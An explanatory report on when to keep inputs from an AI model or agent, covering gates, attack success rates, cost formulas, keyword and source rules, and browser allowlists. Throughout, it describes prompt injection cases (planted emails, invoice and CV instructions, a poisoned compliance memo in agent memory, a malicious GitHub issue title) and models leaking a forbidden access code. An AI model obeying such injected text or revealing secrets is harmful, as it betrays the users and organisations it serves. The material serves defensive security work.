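# Deciding which inputs an AI system should be kept from seeing

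## What reaches a model and what withholding means

Input withholding means stopping some material before an AI language model reads it. The material may be a user's question, a web page, an email, a file or a password. The check that does this is called a gate, and it can pass an input to the model, change it first, send it elsewhere or block it. Gates are used in chatbots, where the main concern is what users ask for, and in assistants that work through mail, files and websites, where much of the text comes from strangers.

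OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrates a risk in the company's browser assistant with a hypothetical case. A user asks the assistant to summarize unread mail, and one email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The paper also describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email telling the assistant to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

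### What enters the context

The assistant in this example is an agent, a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines agents by four abilities: perceiving inputs from their surroundings, planning over several steps, calling outside tools, and updating their memory. The model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output.

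*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's context fills up. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, other software executes it, and the result goes into the context for the next round. In the mailbox case, the system prompt might run to a page and the request to one sentence. The tool then returns forty emails, so strangers wrote most of the text the model has read by the time it writes its summary.

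Wang and colleagues count the two prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted. Database documents and training data fall in between, since most research trusts them but some attacks go through them. Files deserve the same caution, because a user who uploads an invoice vouches for the request but not necessarily for every line the supplier wrote. With memory, the added problem is delay. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. A filter that checks only new inputs would miss this.

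### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Developers largely fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models have no equivalent separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one stretch as a command and another as material to work on. Developers can add delimiters, role labels and warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates as useful engineering practice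 but not a hard security boundary.

Telling the model to ignore every request in an email would not work either. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an outsider's email asking when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary, the question is data to report. If the user wants replies sent, the same question implies an instruction to answer it, and answering may break the company's rule against sharing project details. Whether a text is data or an instruction therefore depends on the task. Kariyappa and Suh rank the sources of instructions from highest to lowest as system prompt, user, conversation history and tool results, and want the model to follow the higher source when two conflict.

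Models follow such a ranking imperfectly. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures this failure with 9,160 test items. In one, the model has to judge whether a passage is positive or negative in tone, and the passage ends with an unrelated question about the name for a group of crows. A model that answers "murder" has treated data as an instruction. The separation score is based on the questions a model answers when they appear in its instructions, and is the share of those it leaves unanswered when they appear in the data. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, or 95.3% with the best prompt the researchers found. Further training raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but those models then answered only 50.0% of the questions in their instructions, down from 67.8%.

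These models are old now, but newer ones still show the weakness when the surrounding text is realistic. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested an operator's instruction against a later, conflicting line, first alone and then inside ordinary working text. With the working text, 25 of 26 model configurations followed the later line more than half the time. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed the operator's instruction 47.39% of the time without the working text and 15.38% with it.

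Could a better model close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that a broad class of models cannot guarantee it. Such a model turns trusted and untrusted text into vectors in one shared space. Suppose a test has to recover from a vector whether the text behind it was trusted, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error any test can reach is

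$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible test still errs 1% of the time. Overlap is certain where text first enters the model, because a word like "should" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where the surrounding text has altered the vectors, the proof assumes overlap. A further step concerns training: no finite set of examples can certify that a model decides alike on every possible encoding of the same content.

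The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the failure rate could still be tiny. It also doesn't apply to designs that enforce separation, for instance by having a program outside the model decide which tool calls may run. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself, rotating the vectors that represent data so that they differ from those of instructions from the start. This improved separation scores even without safety training. But the model still processes data and instructions together in later steps, so the method probably falls short of the hard barrier Pant and colleagues have in mind.

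The best recent models resist most attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those were independent single trials, the result would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of about 2%. That rate may be low enough for summarizing newsletters, but it may not be for an agent that can move money.

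### Four reasons to withhold

**The input could take over the model.** Prompt injection is text that an outsider puts in material a model reads, to try to make the model act for the outsider. The stranger's email is one example, and attackers already send such mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports cases described by the security firm Barracuda. In one, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a fake urgent item changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary would have wired money to the attacker. A model can also follow instructions in an email whose sender means no harm. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a coworker asked for a confirmation message in a friendly email, and a model told only to summarise the email sent one.

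**The input asks for dangerous help.** The user wants something the model should not provide, such as help with a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It usually comes from the user, whereas a prompt injection works against the user. The source of the text is therefore little help in spotting a jailbreak, and a gate has to judge the content. Developers can put this protection outside the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that the two Anthropic products in its title are the same model, and that only Fable has classifiers (models trained to sort inputs, usually into "allow" and "flag") placed over it.

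**The input holds a secret the model could leak.** Withholding a secret is safer than telling the model not to reveal it. Kariyappa and Suh describe a test in which the system prompt contained an access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The model mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning, then included the code in its answer. Agents can also fetch information they weren't given, so keeping a login key out of the prompt achieves little if the agent can open the file that holds it. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, gave agents a command line and tested attacks aimed at stealing login keys and passwords stored on the same machine.

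**The input would spoil the model's judgement.** If a model has seen a test's answer key, its result no longer shows what it can do unaided. A model grading essays may lean towards a mark that another grader has written in the margin. Neither text contains an instruction or anything harmful, and the answer key is acceptable input once the test is over. A classifier trained to spot dangerous text is therefore unlikely to flag it, so somebody has to write a rule for the particular task. Injection can spoil judgement too. Barracuda also found a CV with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10.

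### Five points of intervention

A developer can try to stop the stranger's email from doing harm at several points, but only intervening at the earliest one keeps the model from seeing the text.

| Where the check acts | What the model has read by then | In the mailbox case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads | None of the blocked text | A gate removes the email from the batch |
| After it reads, before it answers | The whole email | A monitor notices the conflict and interrupts |
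| On its output | The email, and it has drafted an answer | A check finds a false "urgent" item in the summary |
| On its tool calls | The email, and it has chosen an action | A rule refuses to send mail to an unknown address |
| In its training data | Possibly the whole email | Developers left certain material out of training long before |

Strictly speaking, only the top row counts as withholding. The gate may itself be a model, in which case a model does read the email, but not the one that can use the user's tools. Sending a flagged request to a less capable model, known as fallback, also withholds it from the stronger one. An activation probe, which reads the main model's internal activity, belongs in the second row because the main model has already processed the input by then. Filtering the training data removes knowledge, but a model trained without a subject can still read about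 it in an attached file.

Of the 41 papers on prompt injection defences that Wang and colleagues sorted, 18 deal with the text going into or out of the model, 7 with the inside of the model, and 16 with the actions an agent takes.

The case for a separate check rests partly on an experiment by Kariyappa and Suh. They told the model Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange of chat separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. But when they asked the same model only whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. They therefore run a second copy of the model beside the first to look only for conflicts. If it finds one, the system discards the draft, adds a warning after the offending message and starts again. The stranger's email stays in the context throughout, so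 this is monitoring, not withholding. An alternative monitor reviews the finished draft. On GPT-5.3, the better of the two monitors cut rule-breaking by 86% against fixed attacks and by 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence.

### What the measures mean

A gate's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through (false negatives), and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags (false positives). Tests of a whole agent measure three other rates. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Clean utility is the share of the user's tasks the agent completes when no attack is present, and utility under attack is the share it completes during an attack.

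Suppose a team tests a mail agent on 50 tasks, once with a clean mailbox and once with a single malicious email added.

- The gate catches 40 of the 50 malicious emails, a miss rate of 20%.
- It also flags 30 of 1,000 harmless emails, a false-alarm rate of 3%.
- Ten malicious emails reach the model, which acts on five of them. The attack success rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%.
- With the clean mailbox the agent finishes 45 tasks, so clean utility is 90%. Two of the five failures happened because the gate had removed an email the task needed.
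- With the attacks present it finishes 41 tasks, a utility under attack of 82%.

The last figure and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an agent can both write the summary and forward the tax documents, or do neither.

An attack can still fail after its hostile text reaches the model. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) recorded 14,560 runs of an agent under attack. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of them, and the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the hostile text reached the model but the attack did not meet the criteria for even partial success. The results depend heavily on how the runs are scored. The rate of partial compliance was 2.0% under one judging procedure and 7.3% under another.

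Published attack success rates are hard to compare for other reasons too. They vary widely by model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) ran the same kinds of attack on five models and got rates from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on long command-line tasks and found rates from 3.2% to 41.9%, with a mean of 19.6%. Rates also depend on what counts as success. Nguyen and colleagues count a run as compromised only if the injected text changed what the agent did or decided, so a run in which the agent only quotes the text does not count. Models also sometimes produce the result an attacker would want without being attacked. In a CV-screening test, *LongPIBench* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 did this 5% of the time, against 98% under the most effective hand-written attack, so the attack does not account for the full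 98%.

The number of attempts may be the easiest detail to overlook. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt 78.6% of attacks had succeeded. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

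## When to withhold an input and when to trust the model

Assigning losses to these rates turns them into a decision rule. A mail agent's operator can let the model read everything, put a gate in front of the model, or block a whole source, such as all mail from outside the company. Each choice has an expected loss, which is the average loss per input over many inputs, and the choice with the lowest expected loss is usually the right one.

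### Comparing expected losses

The comparison needs seven quantities:

- p, the share of inputs that are harmful
- a, the chance that the model mishandles a harmful input when there is no gate
- L, the loss when it does
- m, the gate's miss rate
- f, the gate's false-alarm rate
- C, the cost of withholding a harmless input
- a′, the chance that the model mishandles a harmful input that got past the gate

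Trusting the model costs, per input,

$$p\,a\,L$$

and using a gate costs

$$p\,m\,a'L + (1-p)\,f\,C$$

The first term of the second formula covers harmful inputs that the gate misses and the model then mishandles, and the second covers harmless inputs that the gate blocks. Excluding the source altogether results in a loss of about (1−p)C, because it also removes every harmless input.

This example applies the rule to a mail agent, using invented figures. One email in 1,000 is malicious, a successful attack costs $10,000, losing a harmless email costs $1, and the gate misses 20% of malicious emails.

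| Model's failure rate | Gate's false-alarm rate | Trusting the model | Using the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = a′ = 5% | 1% | $0.50 | $0.11 |
| a = a′ = 0.3% | 1% | $0.03 | $0.016 |
| a = a′ = 0.3% | 5% | $0.03 | $0.056 |
| a = 0.3%, a′ = 1.5% | 1% | $0.03 | $0.04 |

Excluding outside mail would cost about $1 per email in every row. The gate saves 39 cents an email when the model fails 5% of the time, but just over a cent when the model fails 0.3% of the time. With the more reliable model, a gate that flags 5% of harmless mail costs more than the attacks it prevents. Even if the gate flags only 1% of harmless mail, more than nine in ten flagged emails would be harmless.

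To see how the last row can arise, suppose a company receives 1,000 malicious emails. Without a gate, the model acts on three of them. The gate stops 800, and the model acts on 1.5% of the remaining 200, which is again three. The gate has stopped only emails that the model would have handled safely, so the company has to deal with false alarms and is no better protected. This can happen because the emails that get past a gate aren't a random sample. Crude attacks tend to fail against both the gate and the model, while subtle ones may get past both, particularly if the gate is itself a language model with similar training. Multiplying a model's published failure rate by a gate's published miss rate assumes that the two fail independently, and will probably overstate the gate's benefit. It is safer to run the same attacks with and without the gate and compare the success rates.

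If a and a′ are equal, the gate stops paying for itself once the model's failure rate falls below

$$a^{*} = \frac{(1-p)\,f\,C}{p\,L\,(1-m)}$$

With the original figures (a 1% false-alarm rate), that is 0.125%, or one malicious email in 800. To show with 95% confidence that a model does better than this, a team would need to run about 2,400 independent attacks and see every one fail.

The formulas leave out the cost of running the gate. GitHub Next's *Canary* describes a gate in which several cheap models vote on an input before an agent reads it. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, tested versions of the gate in June 2026 on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The test covered changes to software packages and conversations with prompt injections. A single strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, missed 1.0% of the harmful inputs and raised no false alarms. The best trio of cheaper models missed 1.4%,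 also with no false alarms. A trio with a lower billing rate missed the same share but flagged 1.0% of the harmless inputs. The harmful examples came from existing collections, so these gates would probably miss more inputs from attackers trying to evade them.

Opus 4.8 used about 32,000 tokens per input in that test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for those newer models, so 32,000 tokens would cost roughly 25 cents. That is eight times the expected loss from trusting the model in the 0.3% case. A 500-token email would cost less than half a cent. A strong model may therefore be affordable for screening email but far too expensive for long documents, unless a successful attack would cost much more than $10,000.

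The value of p can also change. Attackers repeat what works, so if an agent has gained access to the payroll since last year, last year's low share of malicious mail is weak evidence of the share it will receive now.

### Cases that favour withholding

Sometimes C is close to zero because the task does not need the input. An agent looking for a free meeting slot needs the times in a calendar but not the notes that strangers attach to their invitations. If withholding a harmless note costs half a cent instead of a dollar, exclusion becomes the cheapest option in the 0.3% case, at half a cent compared with 0.6 cents for the gate and 3 cents for trusting the model. Exclusion also doesn't require estimating m or a′, the hardest quantities to measure.

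Irreversible harm raises L. A wrong calendar entry takes a few minutes to fix, but nobody can recall a tax return once the agent has mailed it to a stranger. Expected cost is also a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $10, but a firm that could not survive the loss should be willing to pay much more than that to avoid the risk.

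L depends on what an attacker can reach through the agent, so it can be large even when the input looks trivial. GitHub Next recounts an incident that began with a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue, a short public note in which users report bugs. An AI workflow that sorted issues read the title, which eventually led to a compromised release of the coding tool Cline. The release installed a separate AI agent on developers' machines, about 4,000 of them according to the account that GitHub Next cites. A team that set L by the seemingly harmless task of sorting bug reports would have set it far too low.

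Secrets should be withheld, because a model that never sees a secret can't leak it, whereas a model trusted to resist attacks still might. Withholding them usually has little downside, because the software that carries out a tool call can add a login key after the model has written the call.

The decision is simpler for material that would spoil the model's judgement. When every essay carries another grader's mark, p is 1, and the only downside of removing the marks is the work involved.

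The opposite conditions favour trusting the model. If a gate withholds the other side's contract, a lawyer who wants a summary of it cannot get one, so C is the value of the whole task. If the model has no tools and no confidential material in its context, the worst likely result is a misleading summary, which she can check against the contract.

### How well current models resist injection

When C is large, the decision depends heavily on a, which has fallen quickly in the best models. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded after 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.0% against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest improvement over its predecessor in agent safety tests was in resistance to prompt injection.

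The formula takes a success rate per try, so a 15-attempt figure can't go straight into it. If 2.0% is the share of scenarios that attackers broke at least once in 15 tries, the average success rate per try is between 0.13%, if they broke each of those scenarios only once, and 2.0%, if they succeeded on every try. The lower end is almost exactly the break-even point in the invented example.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, covers newer models. It adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. The last two columns below apply the formulas to its attack success rates, with a = a′ and the invented mail-agent figures for everything else.

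| Model | Attack success rate | Trusting the model | Using the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (±2.2) | $0.24 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% (±2.9) | $0.43 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (±3.8) | $0.76 | $0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (±4.2) | $1.00 | $0.21 |

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is not on the leaderboard. Judging by the margins of error, each model had roughly 200 runs, too few to separate neighbours in the ranking. Still, on these rates the gate is the best option by a wide margin for all four models, and trusting Fable 5.2 would be as bad as shutting out the source.

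Claude Opus 5 also scored 10.0% on this benchmark, although every attack failed in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. The difference may come partly from the setting, since Anthropic tested the model in its own software, and probably also comes from the choice of attacks. PromptArmor based its attacks on ones its staff had discovered in real products, and it advertises the highest success rates of any benchmark against leading models. Its figures therefore reflect skilled attacks, and most malicious email is likely to be cruder. A team protecting a newsletter summariser could reasonably use a lower value of a than a team protecting a bank's trading desk.

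How an attack reaches the model also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the injection came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. A failure rate measured in chat would therefore understate the risk for an agent that reads email.

Models also change quickly enough to make old estimates useless. On PromptArmor's benchmark, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra. The owner of a gate therefore has to reassess with each new model whether the gate is worth its false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same is true of injection tests.

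Finally, if the gate uses a fallback model, the model that answers may not be the one whose failure rate a the team looked up. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If the fallback model reads the harmful input and has the same tools, the cost of gating includes a third term, p(1−m)a_F L, where a_F is that model's chance of mishandling the input. Suppose the main model fails 0.3% of the time and the fallback model 5%. In the invented example, the extra term is $0.40 per email, so the agent costs more than ten times as much with the gate as without it. The result can differ when the concern is dangerous help instead of injection, because a weaker model may have less dangerous help to give.

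### Where to put the gate

A gate can only stop text that passes through it, so whoever builds one should begin by listing every entrance to the context.

| Entrance | Who can write there | Where a gate has to check |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user, or someone whose text the user pasted | Before the message reaches the model |
| Uploaded file | Whoever wrote the file | On all the text the model will receive, including text a person would not see |
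| Document collection | Anyone who can add a document | On each document a search returns |
| Web pages and other tool results | Often strangers | On each result, before the model's next step |
| Memory | The agent, possibly repeating a stranger | When the agent saves an entry, and again when it recalls one |
| Other agents' output | Another model, and anyone who influenced it | When one agent hands work to the next |

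A gate misses every attack that arrives through an input it doesn't check, however well it did in testing. Suppose a gate on users' messages misses only 1% of the attacks in those messages, but 60% of all attacks arrive in tool results, which it doesn't check. The whole system then misses 60.4% of attacks. If all the attacks arrive in tool results, the gate is worse than no gate, because it catches none of them and still raises false alarms.

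Leong (2026) tested this in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* with an attack on an agent's memory. The agent could search a collection of documents, save facts to a memory that lasted between sessions, and send email. The attacker could only add documents to the collection. Two added documents, one written as a compliance memo, led the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address.

Each run had four sessions, and the software wiped the conversation history after each one. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked for a project status email in the fourth. The attack counted as a success if the agent emailed the attacker in any session. Leong tried six defences on nine open-weight models chosen because they had proved vulnerable, and ran each combination 40 times.

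| Defence | What it acts on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% |
| Relevance filter | User's query | 88.9% |
| Injection classifier | User's query | 88.9% |
| Injection classifier | Retrieved documents | 88.9% |
| Small language model as judge | Retrieved documents | 88.9% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | The model's instructions | 77.8% |
| Removal of the memory-recall tool | The agent's tools | 11.1% |

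The filters on the query achieved nothing because the query contained nothing to find. A request to look up and save compliance rules is harmless. The memo entered the context later, when the search tool returned it, and by then the filter had finished its work. A better classifier in the same position would have done no better. (The 0.3-point difference from having no defence comes from one undefended run that timed out.)

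The filters on retrieved documents were in the right place but too weak. The classifier was built from only 60 examples and removed none of the documents. The small judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, never flagged the memo, and neither did a 7-billion-parameter judge in a follow-up. When Leong showed the memo to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms in 50 trials with harmless compliance documents. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single memo, and Leong did not test these judges inside a working agent.

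The percentages in the table also look more precise than they are. Most models did the same thing in all 40 runs, so 88.9% means that eight of the nine sent the mail every time. The drop to 77.8% with security rules comes from a single model, and Leong later could not reproduce that model's original vulnerability.

Removing the recall tool worked much better, but the memo was still in the document collection, and some models searched the collection and found the instruction again. Three models that Leong ran through a cloud service sent the mail in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs with the tool removed. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 did so in 74.7% of runs. When Leong also removed document search in the final session, the attack failed in all 905 runs across GPT-5.1 and a smaller model. None of the six defences checked what the agent saved to memory. Adding such a check would be worth testing,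 since saving the instruction lets the attack outlast the first session.

Leong's work also shows that a test can greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed. An early trial of 21 leading models found no successful attacks in 210 runs, but the document collection was empty, so no model received the memo. With the documents loaded, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sent the mail in all 10 runs. GPT-5.4 sent it in none of 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft, but in all 20 runs when the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email. A useful test has to get the hostile text to the model and then give the model an opportunity to act on it. The test also needs to be repeated after an upgrade, because GPT-5 sent the mail in 1 run out of 10, while the later GPT-5.1 sent it in all 10.

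An injection may also fool a gate that is itself a language model. GitHub Next's design limits the damage by giving the three models that vote no tools and letting them answer only "harmful" or "harmless". An injection can therefore cause a wrong vote, but it can't make the gate send an email. Ordinary software counts the votes and blocks an input unless at least two models call it harmless.

Each gate also needs a definition of harm that fits the point of entry it guards. GitHub Next describes a software update that contains both a note telling AI reviewers to call the update safe and a new script that runs during installation. A gate that checks for prompt injection should flag the note, while one that checks for malicious software should flag the script and would have reason to do so even without the note.

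### Removing knowledge in training instead

Developers can act much earlier, by leaving dangerous subjects out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The models' unrelated abilities did not suffer, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But the models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the context, for example through a search tool.

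Filtering the training data can therefore partly replace a gate when the model would have to answer a dangerous question from what it knows, but uploaded files and search results still need a gate. Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's gate.

Filtering a subject out of the training data does almost nothing against prompt injection. A mail agent needs no specialist knowledge to forward someone's tax documents to a stranger. It only needs to follow instructions and use email, which its job already requires. Filtering also doesn't protect a company's passwords, which reach the model through its context and were probably never in the training data.

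A gate is also easier to vary from one user to another. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos instead of Fable. If Anthropic had removed the biology from the training data, every user would have lost that knowledge, including these organisations. An approved biologist could restore some of it by putting the papers in the context, but so could an attacker who had them.

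## Excluding inputs by keyword or by source

The gates that need the least computation don't use a model. A keyword gate searches an input for particular words or patterns, while a source rule checks only where the input came from. Both run in a fraction of a second and always give the same result for the same input, and anyone can read the rule to see why it blocked something.

### How a keyword gate works

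Suppose a company is developing a battery under the code name Ember and wants to keep the project hidden from its general office assistant. A keyword gate processes each document in four steps:

1. It normalises the text, because computers can store what looks like one word in several ways. "EMBER" and "ember" consist of different characters, some East Asian documents use full-width letters, and a word copied from a PDF may contain an invisible hyphen. The gate changes everything to lower case, converts variant letters to ordinary ones with a standard Unicode procedure called NFKC, and removes invisible characters.
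2. It searches the result for "ember" as a whole word. A search for the bare letters would also flag "September", "member" and "remember".
3. It applies exceptions. The company might exempt the folder where the facilities team keeps its fire-safety notices.
4. It acts on any remaining match, for instance by blocking the document or asking a person to review it.

This gate will block an insurance claim about a garden shed that a stray ember set alight. It will pass an email about "the new battery that the Leeds team is announcing in March", even though the writer wasn't trying to hide anything. Someone who was trying could get past it more easily. The exception creates another gap, because the battery's own fire-safety certificate may end up in the exempt folder.

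Adding words to the list lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 documents concern the project. Sixty of them use the code name, and 20 unrelated documents contain the word "ember", so the miss rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 0.2%. If the company adds "battery" to the list, the gate catches another 30 project documents but also flags 400 about laptops and smoke alarms. The miss rate falls to 10%, the false-alarm rate rises to 4.2%, and more than four in five flagged documents are unrelated to the project.

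Normalisation can damage a document. Removing some invisible characters changes the spelling of words in Persian and Hindi, and a login key stops working if its capitals change. A gate can avoid this by searching a normalised copy and passing on the original, but then the model may receive hidden text that the gate deleted from the copy before searching it. Such a gate should therefore flag any document with unexpected invisible characters.

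### Exact strings

Keyword lists work far better on strings that have no other meaning. A login key is a long random sequence, so it practically never appears by accident, and a paraphrase of it wouldn't work as a key. The gate should check for keys before it converts text to lower case. It should also store the keys in hashed form, because leaking a plain list of all the company's keys would be worse than leaking any single document.

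Account numbers are nearly as easy, because many contain check digits, which software can calculate from the rest of the number. Adding this check to a search for numbers of the right length removes about 90% of the accidental matches for payment cards and about 99% for international bank account numbers.

Many test makers also put a unique marker, known as a canary string, in their files so that AI developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training data. A gate on search results can look for the same marker. However, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that third parties had removed the marker from some copies of two well-known tests before re-uploading them.

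### China's keyword requirement

China's national standard for public generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires providers to check users' input with "keywords, classification models, and other means", according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers must also set and announce a limit on illegal or "unhealthy" inputs, and take measures such as suspension against users who exceed it. The standard's predecessor, TC260-003, fixed the limit at three such inputs in a row or five in a day, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

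An appendix to the 2025 standard, marked "for reference", describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the provider updates at least once a week. It should contain at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, such as separatism, terrorism and obscenity, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so providers choose which risks most of the keywords cover. The appendix is about preparing safety assessments, so 10,000 isn't strictly a minimum for the list that screens users' input, though a provider would probably use the same library for both.

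Under the appendix, classifiers should cover all 31 risks in the standard, but the keywords have to cover only 17. The other 14 include defamation, disclosure of trade secrets and inaccurate answers in services such as medical information. This division makes sense because no particular word marks a sentence as false or defamatory. Keywords have a larger role on phones and other devices, where the standard calls for providers to use technologies such as keyword libraries to check what the model generates.

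A provider that blocked every input containing a listed word would probably have failed another part of the 2024 document. The document called for testing the model on at least 300 questions it should answer, and allowed it to refuse no more than 5% of them. The question bank had to cover China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, subjects where a long keyword list is likely to block acceptable questions. CSET notes that it is unclear how enforceable the 2025 standard's more stringent measures are.

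### Limiting which sites an agent can read

To apply a source rule, software checks a page's address, a file's location or an email's sender against a list. It doesn't have to judge what the text means, so rewording the text doesn't change the result. A blocklist excludes the sources it names and lets in every new one, while an allowlist admits only the sources it names. Both treat all material from a source alike, so neither helps against a hostile comment on a permitted site.

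Google's Chrome browser creates an allowlist for each task its agent performs. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls these lists Agent Origin Sets, where an origin is roughly one website. The agent may only read the sites in one set, but it may also click and type on those in another. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients delivered, the recipe site could go in the read-only set and the grocer's site in the other. If the recipe page contains an advertisement from an unrelated company, Chrome doesn't send the advertisement to the model.

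Chrome enforces the sets, but a separate gating function decides which sites are relevant enough to include. The agent can't add a site without the gating function's approval. Because that decision requires judgement, Google keeps web content away from the gating function so that a hostile page can't influence it directly. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Even the full design would let the agent read fake reviews on the grocer's own pages, and Parker names user reviews as one place where injections appear.

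Chrome also has a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banks and sites with personal medical information, which the agent may not open until the user confirms. A company could block such categories completely if its agents never need them. The block would miss a new bank's site until someone added it to the list.

Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's content, even when both appear on the same page, but AI agents can weaken this protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested whether it still held in seven browser agents in January and February 2026. They demonstrated cross-site content theft in ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, which would still need a successful prompt injection. In these products, the protection depended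 on the model's ability to resist injection.

Google announced its origin sets less than two months before the tests began, so a buyer should test the installed version instead of relying on a published design. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox received only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. Roesner and Kohlbrenner judged these agents more secure, but the agents could also do less.

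### Restricted browsing

OpenAI offers a stricter setting for ChatGPT users with sensitive data. The setting, described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, limits web browsing to cached (stored) copies of pages and turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. Opening a live page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and a hijacked model could put private data into that request. With cached pages, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's software disables the tools, so the restriction doesn't depend on how the model responds to a hostile page.

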